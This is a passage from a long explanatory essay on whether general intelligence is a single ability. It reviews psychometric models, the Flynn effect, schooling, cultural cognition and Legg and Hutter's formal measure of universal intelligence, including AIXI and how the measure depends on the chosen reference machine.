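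Gignac raised another objection in 2016, arguing that mutualism should leave extra correlations between broad abilities after the effect of *g* is removed. *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016) disputes this with simulations in which the mutualism model doesn't behave as he assumed, so the 2014 finding is the stronger objection.

### Bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, revised Thomson's idea to fit modern research on attention and memory. They think mental tests draw on two kinds of process. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, called executive processes, control attention, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Different tests draw on different sets of executive processes, but they use these processes so often that the sets overlap a lot.

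Kovacs and Conway also changed how the parts combine. Thomson's model adds skills together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. In Kovacs and Conway's model, a weak executive process limits the whole performance, so someone who forgets the question halfway through will get it wrong, however good her vocabulary is.

Suppose a person's chance of solving a problem is her chance of keeping her attention on it multiplied by her chance of handling the material. Two people each have a 90% chance of handling verbal material and a 50% chance of handling spatial material. The first keeps her attention on the problem 90% of the time, so she solves 81% of the verbal problems and 45% of the spatial ones. The second keeps her attention on it only 30% of the time, so she solves 27% and 15%. The second person's scores are lower and closer together because poor attention limits both.

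This helps to explain why *g* accounts for more of the differences between scores among people of low ability than among people of high ability, a finding that neither Spearman's model nor Thomson's predicts in its simple form. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, count it among several well-known findings that process overlap explains. Kovacs and Conway designed the theory with many of these findings in mind, so confirming new predictions would be stronger evidence for it.

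In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway treat an IQ score as an index of many abilities and deny that it measures a single underlying one. Similarly, a price index rises when prices rise but doesn't cause shops to charge more.

The theory supports Hanson less than it might seem to. If a few executive processes limit performance on many tasks, an engineer who improved one of them would make a mind better at every task that process limits. Hanson allows a similar exception for artificial restrictions, and process overlap suggests that every human mind has some natural restrictions.

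### Forty-four thousand volunteers and sixteen brains

To support his explanation of the common factor, Hanson cites *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, a 2012 paper by Adam Hampshire and colleagues. More than 44,000 people took 12 mental tests online, and 16 others took the same tests in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at brain areas that are active in many demanding tasks and found two networks, one involved in short-term memory and the other in reasoning.

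They also found separate factors for memory and reasoning in the online scores. Tests that relied heavily on one brain network tended to load on the matching factor. The researchers concluded that people's scores correlate because most tests use more than one network, and that a single general ability isn't needed to explain this. Their university said in a press release that the study "debunks the IQ myth".

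Haier and colleagues objected that the conclusion came from the method. Hampshire and colleagues had found a strong general factor in their brain data before rotation, but then chose a rotation that forced the factors to be uncorrelated, so their analysis couldn't show that the factors were independent. Haier and colleagues also complained that the paper gave no ages, sexes or test scores for the 16 people in the scanner, and that three of the 16 didn't fit the two-network pattern.

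In their reply, Hampshire and Owen (2014) said the odd results from those three people almost certainly came from noise such as head movements. They defended the rotation by pointing out that the unrotated general factor in the brain data correlated only 0.17 with the one in the test scores. The two networks also appeared without rotation. Across the 12 tests, activity in one right frontal region correlated 0.91 with activity in the matching left region, but only 0.06 with activity in another frontal region.

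These correlations come from only 12 tests, so they are imprecise. A result of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.7. The defence gives good reason to think there are two networks, but that isn't enough to rule out *g*.

The scans show which networks each test uses, whereas *g* describes how people differ. Swimming may depend mostly on the arms and running mostly on the legs, but the same pupils may be strong in both. Hampshire and Owen accept that the capacities of the two networks could be highly correlated across people, but argue that if such a general influence explained everything, the networks wouldn't match the factors in the test scores. That rules out *g* as the only factor, but the layered model already includes other factors below *g*.

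Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014) compared the two accounts in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability* and defended a general factor above the narrower ones. Discover's *How Intelligent is IQ?* argues that if every test needs both memory and reasoning, the sum of a person's memory and reasoning works as a *g* score, since it affects performance on every test.

Even if the study's critics were wrong, its results would also be too weak to support Hanson's view that the mind has thousands of modules, because it found only two networks, and both contribute to nearly every task. An engineer who could improve either network would improve most mental abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

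Later brain research hasn't settled the matter. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (2021), Soreq, Violante, Hampshire and colleagues trained a computer to tell which of 12 tasks a person was doing from the state of their brain networks. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Tasks with similar network states also tended to have similar patterns of scores. This fits Thomson's idea of overlapping samples, but a general ability could still affect how well all the networks work.

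The 2024 study *Choosing explanation over performance* used connections between brain areas to predict people's scores. It predicted general intelligence better than acquired knowledge or reasoning about new problems, whichever set of connections it used. So information about *g* isn't confined to one part of the brain. But total scores contain less chance variation than scores for narrower abilities, which may partly explain why they were easier to predict.

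### Do groups have a *g* of their own?

A group of people has no single brain, so studying groups can test whether a common factor requires one. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a variety of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two experiments, a common factor explained about 43% of the differences in performance between groups, close to the usual figure for individuals.

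The factor correlated only weakly with the members' intelligence, at 0.15 for their average and 0.19 for the cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one person did most of the talking.

Other researchers have disputed nearly all of this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that they don't support a general factor. They showed by simulation that a few groups making little effort on every task could make it look as if there were one. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns to speak made no difference.

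In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined data from 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill. That is much more evidence than any single study offers, but some of the people who first proposed the factor took part in the analysis, and the data came from the same kinds of short task.

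If the group factor is real and mostly reflects how members work together, a system made of separate minds can be better or worse at many things at once, and one broad cause would be how the group is organised. This would fit Yudkowsky's belief that architecture matters, although there is no sign that well-organised groups reorganise themselves ever faster. If Bates and Gupta are right, the group factor just reflects the members' individual *g*.

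### Genes, exams and jobs

Researchers who believe in a real common cause rely heavily on genetics. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that differ between people. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's reasoning better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, that suggests some of the genetic differences that affect vocabulary also affect reasoning. The genetic correlation between two tests measures how much the same genetic differences influence both.

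Many twin studies have found high genetic correlations between mental tests, and researchers can now also estimate these correlations from DNA. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues did so for seven tests from UK Biobank, a large medical study, and found an average genetic correlation of 0.53. A single genetic factor explained about 58% of the genetic influence on the tests, although this share varied a lot between tests.

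That makes it very unlikely that test scores correlate only because some children go to better schools or have richer parents. It doesn't rule out the other models. On the imaginary sports day, suppose each of the ten body parts has its own genes. Results in two events that use the shoulders will both depend on the shoulder genes, so they will have a genetic correlation even though no gene affects overall fitness. In mutualism, a gene that improves vocabulary will also improve reasoning, because vocabulary helps reasoning grow. Choice of partners could also add to the correlations, as Hanson suggests, if people with good verbal skills often have children with people who are good at maths.

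In 2014, Matthew Panizzon and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of a common cause in the test scores of middle-aged male twins. If genes and upbringing both act through *g*, they should affect the tests in the same pattern, with the largest effects on the tests with the highest loadings on *g*. The two patterns could differ if *g* is only a summary. A layered model with *g* at the top fitted the scores best, and genetic differences accounted for 86% of the differences in *g* among the men.

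This study is among the better evidence for a common cause, because its result could have contradicted one. But Thomson's model can produce the same result if all the small skills are about equally heritable, since genes and upbringing would then affect every overlap between tests in the same proportion. The study therefore rules out models in which genes and upbringing act on quite different sets of skills.

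Test scores also predict how people do at school and at work. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and reported in 2007 that *g* at age 11 correlated 0.81 with overall results in national exams at 16. The link with job performance is weaker, with Paul Sackett and colleagues estimating in 2022 that it correlates about 0.31 with general ability tests, well below the older figure of 0.51.

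These results are hard to reconcile with the view that *g* is only a knack for taking IQ tests. They don't show whether *g* is one ability, because exams and jobs also draw on many skills. A score that summed 10,000 separate skills would also predict exam results if exams used a large sample of the same skills.

The stability of *g* across different sets of tests also fails to distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's, because it depends only on the size of the correlations between tests, and both models produce those correlations. If every test in two different sets of 20 correlates 0.5 with every other, the total scores from the two sets will correlate at about 0.95, because what is peculiar to each test mostly averages out. Stability does count against a version of Thomson's model in which different sets of tests draw on mostly separate skills.

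### Fitting the models against one another

Since each model can explain most of these findings, researchers have started to fit several models to the same scores. In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine worked out how to judge factor models and network models by the same statistics. In a factor model, tests correlate because an underlying variable affects them all, whereas a network model links the tests directly, as mutualism predicts.

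The network fitted scores from a widely used adult intelligence test better than the models with *g* did. Kan and others later reported that a network built from one country's scores also fitted scores from another, which makes it less likely that the links arose by chance in one sample.

This counts against simple models in which *g* and a few broad abilities account for every correlation. But the researchers found the network's links by searching the data, which can pick up small overlaps between similar tests that a simple factor model leaves out. A *g* model with a few extra links for these overlaps might fit the data just as well.

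A good fit can also wrongly suggest that a general ability exists. Kovacs and Conway simulated scores from people with overlapping processes but no single general ability, and a model with *g* at the top fitted those scores. McFarland, in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, also produced positive correlations from several independent abilities. A researcher with only the scores from either simulation could easily conclude that these people had a general ability.

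Scores collected at one time can't reveal much more about what causes them. The models predict different results when something directly improves only one ability. In Spearman's model, the other scores should stay the same. In mutualism, they should rise over the following months or years, and in process overlap, they should rise at once if the improved ability was the one limiting them.

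## How far do schooling and culture change what the tests measure?

Over the past century, people in many countries became much better at IQ tests. Reported scores don't show this improvement, because publishers recalibrate each new version of a test to keep the average at 100, with about two-thirds of people scoring between 85 and 115. The improvement appears only when researchers judge different generations by the same standard. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented it in the 1980s, and psychologists call it the Flynn effect.

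*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. Scores rose by about 0.28 points a year, so an average person from 1909 would score only about 71 by 2013 standards. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser as saying that nearly a quarter of Americans tested in 1932 would have seemed "deficient" by later standards. That is hard to believe, because the same generation went on to run the country's farms, factories and laboratories.

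Scores rose fastest on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar material, such as choosing the next shape in a pattern. They rose by 0.41 points a year on these tests, 0.30 on spatial tests, and 0.21 on tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. This difference would be odd if schools caused the rise, because schools teach vocabulary and mostly don't teach shape puzzles. Pietschnig and Voracek have little doubt that education contributed, but they don't think it can explain the large gains in reasoning.

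The other explanations they consider don't fully account for the rise in scores either. People may guess more on multiple-choice tests than they used to, but scores still show substantial gains after researchers adjust for guessing. Television and computers can't explain why scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998. Limits on lead in paint and petrol may have added four or five points in the United States, but only since the 1970s.

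In Norway, the rise in scores reversed with men born after 1975. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 and found that the rise and the fall also appear between brothers with the same mother and father. Older brothers don't on average inherit better genes than younger ones, so this counts against some people's suspicion that scores fell because less able parents were having more children. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that less able men were not having more children than others. They conclude that something in the environment caused both trends, but they leave open what it was.

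This is compatible with the twin studies, which found that genes explain much of the difference in *g* between people. Similarly, tall parents tend to have tall children, yet average height rose in many countries within a few generations as people ate better.

### When the same score means different things

A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier if both use it, but the comparison goes wrong if one of them uses a different scale. Mental tests avoid this problem when people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group or generation they belong to. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance.

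In a factor model, the score you would expect from someone is

a + b × ability

where a is the test's starting level and b is how much the score rises with each point of ability. Invariance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. Suppose schools start teaching a trick for number puzzles that is worth five points to every pupil. The starting level has then risen by five, so a young person who scores 105 has only as much ability as an older person who scored 100. If b differs as well, a ten-point gap between two young people doesn't mean the same as a ten-point gap between two older ones.

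Nobody can observe *g* directly, but researchers can check whether scores on several tests changed in proportion to the tests' loadings on *g*. Suppose vocabulary, number puzzles and memory have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If only *g* rose, by 15 points, the three scores should rise by 12, 10.5 and 9 points. If vocabulary instead rose by 3 points and number puzzles by 20, a rise in *g* could not fully explain the changes.

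Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose less on the tests they considered more closely related to *g*, and concluded that the gains were not gains in *g*. That conclusion depends on how they ranked the tests. They put knowledge at the top and reasoning about new material at the bottom, but many psychologists consider shape puzzles, which test such reasoning, one of the best measures of *g*. Some earlier studies had found larger gains on tests more closely related to *g*, some had found smaller gains, and some had found no relationship.

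More direct checks usually find that invariance fails. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared generations on five sets of tests and found that higher ability could not fully account for the gains. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract from the University of Vienna, covers more than 3,000 changes in scores up to 2025. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the narrow ability tested, but the lack of invariance limits what anyone can conclude from these trends.

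When invariance fails, we can't tell from the scores how much of the change was in ability and how much was in the test, though ability may still have changed. This applies to Norway's decline as much as to the earlier rise. For the same reason, the Flynn effect is poor evidence that a whole society can raise its general intelligence by 30 points.

### What a year of school adds

People who stay in education longer have higher IQs, but that could be because clever pupils stay on. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people, which used three methods designed to avoid this problem.

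| Who the researchers compared | Example | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who then had more or less education | British and American adults tested in adolescence and again in midlife | 1.2 points |
| People who did and didn't have to stay longer because of a change in the law | Norway's reform of the 1960s, which added two compulsory years at different times in different places | 2.1 points |
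| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | Israeli pupils of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 points |

The last figure is the largest, but it is also the least certain guide to adults. The children were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed children into adulthood. The yearly gains also can't simply be added up, because twelve years at 5.2 points each would come to 62 points, which is implausibly large.

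The other two figures are smaller but better evidence of a lasting effect, because many of the people were middle-aged or old when they took the tests. Changes in the law also help rule out the possibility that only ambitious pupils stayed on. But these changes affect only pupils who would otherwise have left early, and those pupils may gain more or less from another year than everyone else.

School raised scores on reasoning tests as well as knowledge tests. In the studies of cutoff dates, pupils gained 6.2 points per year on tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. The gain on the other tests suggests that school improves more than the skills it teaches directly.

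Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether school had raised *g* or many particular skills, since most of the studies analysed each test separately. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared the two possibilities directly, using 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills without raising *g*. However, the participants weren't randomly assigned to more or less education, and a single test at 11 can't capture every difference between them.

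Thomson's model, which attributes *g* to many overlapping skills, easily explains broad gains from school. Pupils spend thousands of hours on many subjects, so they pick up skills that many tests use. Mutualism explains these gains just as easily, since a gain in one ability leads to gains in others. Neither explanation requires school to strengthen a single general ability.

### Children who have never been to school

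Comparing people with nine years of school to people with ten shows little about what minds are like without any schooling. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, tested 283 children and teenagers in four groups. One group lived in Britain, and another was made up of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who went to school but usually shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. One of these went to good schools, and the other had never been to school.

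The researchers, including Henrich, used common tests of executive function, the control of attention and behaviour that Kovacs and Conway think accounts for much of *g*. In one test, a child sorts cards by colour, then has to sort the same cards by shape. Almost all British children can switch by the age of five. Among children older than ten, every British child switched, as did all but one of the 41 schooled children from Kunene. But 6 of the 31 Tsimane children and 7 of the 20 unschooled children kept sorting by the old rule.

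The difference was greater when children had to repeat a list of words backwards. Every British child and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words. Most of the children without good schooling could not, even after up to four explanations with examples. When the children only had to repeat the words in order, 35% of the British children remembered more than four, compared with 3% of the other three groups combined. The British children were the youngest on average.

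It is very unlikely that a third of the older unschooled children had less developed brains than British five-year-olds. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings and gather food and firewood. In the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025), Henrich says that researchers have mistaken a particular set of skills for a very general ability, and that these skills are useful for getting by in schools and in societies shaped by schools.

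Unfamiliarity with being tested could explain some of the results. Unschooled adults who get a logic puzzle wrong, for example, often get it right when the experimenter sets it in an imaginary world. Kroupin and colleagues reply that, except in the backwards test, nearly all the children passed checks that they understood the tasks. They concede that they have not proved schooling caused the differences, since families who send their children to school may differ in other ways.

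These tests would fail measurement invariance badly if anyone used them to rank the four groups. A British child's score for remembering words probably partly reflects a habit of silently rehearsing them, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as an unschooled child's score. Kroupin and colleagues imagine the reverse, in which a psychologist from the Himba, a cattle-herding people of the region, tests children in Boston by asking them to take a small herd out for the day. The children do terribly. They do better when she turns herding into a video game, but the game still tests a skill of little use in Boston.

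This complicates Kovacs and Conway's explanation of *g*. If school teaches part of what executive tests measure, some of the bottlenecks that limit people on many tasks come from culture. They could still be general, and teaching could ease them. Kroupin and colleagues accept that people everywhere need some capacity to control their thoughts and actions.

### Learning how to think

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes the cultural explanation further than Henrich does. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that people get ways of thinking from one another, as well as knowledge. She calls these ways of thinking "gadgets", and they include language, imitation and mindreading (working out what other people think and feel).

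Reading is Heyes's clearest example. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms dedicated to it, but writing is only 5,000 or 6,000 years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have built them. Children develop these mechanisms because other people spend years teaching them to read. Heyes thinks children acquire mindreading in much the same way, through conversations about why people do things.

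Heyes argues that genes supply only a "starter kit", most of which humans share with chimpanzees. In her account, evolution made humans friendlier, drew babies' attention to faces and voices, and expanded the general capacities for learning and self-control. Children then use these general capacities to develop specialised ones from what they see and hear. So Heyes agrees with Hanson that adult minds contain many specialised parts, and with Yudkowsky that something general produces them.

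To tell a gadget from an instinct, she asks whether a child's surroundings contain enough information for the child to learn the ability. If they don't, and the child develops it anyway, the missing information probably came from genes. If they do, and children with more opportunity to learn develop the ability sooner or better, it is probably learned.

Some critics accused Heyes of choosing her evidence selectively and pointed to twin studies on the heritability of imitation and mindreading. Those studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because differences in reading ability are also partly genetic, and nobody thinks humans evolved to read. Genes that affect eyesight or memory could make reading easier without having evolved for it. But reading is a favourable example for Heyes, because researchers know when it was invented and how children learn it. Nobody has comparable evidence about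 the origins of language or mindreading. In her reply, Heyes placed gadgets and instincts at opposite ends of a continuum and said that only experiments could show where each ability belongs.

Baggs, Raja and Anderson (2019) agree that culture helps explain what makes humans unique, but think Heyes focuses too narrowly on what happens inside the head. They would count the objects people use as part of the gadget. For example, someone who multiplies large numbers on paper may do very badly without it, so it is misleading to say that school simply gave her a better brain.

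### Practising one thing to get better at another

If people can learn new ways of thinking, it should be possible to teach one that helps with everything. Many companies and schools have tried, using chess, music, computer games or exercises for working memory, which is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* describes the hope that working memory exercises will improve reasoning and, through it, schoolwork.

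Cognitive training has mostly had disappointing results. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, reports that large reviews find hardly any benefit beyond the practised task and similar ones. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* found lasting improvements on other working-memory tasks but only a very small and uncertain improvement in reasoning. Researchers still disagree about whether music training is an exception. *Cognitive Training* warns that when one programme seems to work better than another, the difference may be due to chance.

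The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that practice transfers only as far as two tasks share elements. Learning analytic geometry helps with calculus, but learning Latin helps little with maths. This seems to support Hanson, since a mind made of specialised tools should improve one tool at a time. Yudkowsky's side can answer that general ability depends on how the brain is built, which a few weeks of exercises don't change.

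But the lack of transfer is also hard to explain if the mind is made of overlapping tools, as in Thomson's model. In the earlier example, vocabulary used 6,400 of the 10,000 small skills and number puzzles used 4,900. If each person has an even chance of having each skill, the standard deviation of vocabulary scores, which measures their spread, is 40 skills. Suppose practice gives someone 40 more of the skills that vocabulary uses, picked at random. Their vocabulary score rises by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. About 20 of those skills also help with number puzzles, so their number puzzle score should rise by about 8 points without any practice on that test.

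Training studies find no such transfer. Defenders of Thomson's model therefore have to say that practice mostly improves tricks specific to one task, not the shared skills. Defenders of Spearman's model have to say almost the same thing, that practice improves the specific part of a score but not *g*. The lack of transfer therefore doesn't favour either account of why scores correlate.

An experiment could better distinguish the two views if it changed something broad without teaching skills, for example by removing lead from the water of some towns before others. Researchers would test the children on many tasks, including some unlike anything taught at school, and check for measurement invariance. Hanson could accept a modest gain on every task, because he allows that the whole brain may depend on some shared supply. He would find it much harder to explain a gain that kept growing as that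 supply increased, well beyond the point where every child was healthy.

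## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula that applies to any system?

An intelligence test designed for children in Boston can give misleading results for children in Kunene, and comparing a person with a dog or a program is harder still. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one measure for all of these, as well as for flies, robots and chatbots. They rejected IQ because it only places a person within a group. Such a relative score works poorly for machines, because their abilities may differ by many orders of magnitude and the average machine keeps changing.

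An IQ score can also mean very little for a program. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. A person who does well on shape puzzles will probably do well on many other tasks, but a program written for those puzzles may be useless at everything else.

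### The formula, term by term

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

In one of their examples, somebody keeps tossing two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses each time how many will land heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

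The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. This rule also means they don't have to choose how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 a turn, and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first agent leads 90 points to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment has its own schedule of shrinking rewards, and some schedules favour the explorer.

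K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. Each extra bit of K halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Unequal weights also mean that the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply, since it concerns the average performance of methods when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though the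 polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

An agent that reasons well can still fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible player says yes to the thirteenth, but the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The formula's weights are meant to ensure that good reasoning succeeds on average.

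*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection is fair, because the number puzzle shows that people who set tests prefer simple answers, but the problems an agent meets in the world may not have them.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly in nearly every environment. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. If the shortest program that describes chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds to the score a number that begins with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of the actions that have led to reward after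 each observation, would score higher than Deep Blue.

They were less sure about people. Much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, so they thought a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs.

### One bit can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with built-in list commands, for example, needs only a short program to describe an environment made of lists. So anyone calculating K must first choose a "reference machine", the computer or language used to measure program lengths.

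Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. Agent A does very well in the first environment and badly in the others, while agent B does fairly well in the first and very well in the others.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K and weight on machine 1 | K and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
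| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 5 bits, 1/32 |

On machine 1, B is more intelligent:

- A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.241
- B scores 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.253

On machine 2, A is more intelligent:

- A scores 0.9/2 + 0.1/16 + 0.1/32 = 0.459
- B scores 0.5/2 + 0.8/16 + 0.9/32 = 0.328

Neither agent has changed. One environment's description became a bit shorter and another's became a bit longer, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

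Switching reference machines adds at most the length of a translator to K, because any reference machine can run programs written for any other once it has a translator between them. But even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and translators between real programming languages are much longer.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that we can't usefully rank agents by whether one does at least as well as another in every environment. Such a ranking would avoid the problem, because the better agent would score at least as high on every machine. But whenever two agents would act differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another that does the reverse. Any ranking of the two therefore depends on how much weight each environment gets.

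Leike and Hutter also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives simple ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, but only if both use the same reference machine.

Otherwise, AIXI can score close to 0. For example, an environment could give a reward of 0 forever if an agent starts with the action AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable reference machine can also give almost any agent a score close to the maximum, including one that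 does nothing. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which AIXI gives a high probability to an environment that is ordinary while the agent follows one fixed routine, but never gives reward again if the agent deviates. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it. Since it never tries anything else, it never finds out that the threat is false.

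Programs that only make predictions don't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors for a predictor that favours simple explanations in the same way. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

Such perverse machines are hard to rule out because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring that the machine can easily imitate an ordinary one isn't enough. A bad machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine unless it expects less than 1% of the possible reward needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. One could also require the ordinary machine to imitate the bad one easily, but then somebody has to decide which machine is ordinary. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify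 the most natural machines by how easily machines imitate one another, but he proved that his method gives no answer.

Leike and Hutter's result covers every possible machine, so it doesn't show that rankings would vary much among the few that people might reasonably choose. Researchers need to score real agents to find out whether they would.

### Tests that approximate the formula

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because there is no general way to calculate K. If you find a 50-bit program that describes an environment, you know that K is at most 50. To show that no shorter program describes it, you would have to check what every shorter program produces, and some of them may still be running. No method can always tell whether a running program will ever stop.

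Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by picking environments at random. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular 3-bit program comes up one time in eight and any particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024. Programs therefore come up in proportion to their weights, so an agent's average reward over many random programs estimates its score.

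Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth for random choices. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 random programs. In games of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with random choice last and MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run, first. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter games because it learns slowly. The order hardly changed when they altered details of the BF programming language, such as the number of symbols on its tape.

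This is encouraging, but they tried only one language, as they acknowledge. They also had no independent way to check the ranking, so they could say only that it matched their expectations.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a K of at most 100 almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Veness's sample helps to assess this objection. No single complex environment matters much, since one with a K of 100 has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰, but there are a great many of them. Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more had a significant share of the total weight, and many environments of about 30 symbols already looked incomprehensible to them.

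In 1998 the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado designed the C-test, which consists of letter sequences with a calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two simpler sequences. Hernández-Orallo could calculate these figures because he used a measure that includes a program's running time as well as its length. Even so, according to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

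People who took the C-test got reasonable results, but Legg and Veness objected that it leaves out exploration, because nothing the person does affects what comes next. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried an interactive test in which people and a program searched for rewards in tiny worlds with three, six or nine places. The people did no better than the program, a simple learner that kept a table of how much reward each action had brought.

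Very few people would conclude that the program was as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspected that the worlds contained the kind of simple random patterns that suit programs better than people. That is plausible, but Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score very well. If researchers reject a test whenever people do badly on it, they are using their existing idea of intelligence to choose the test.

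### Counting what a system already knows

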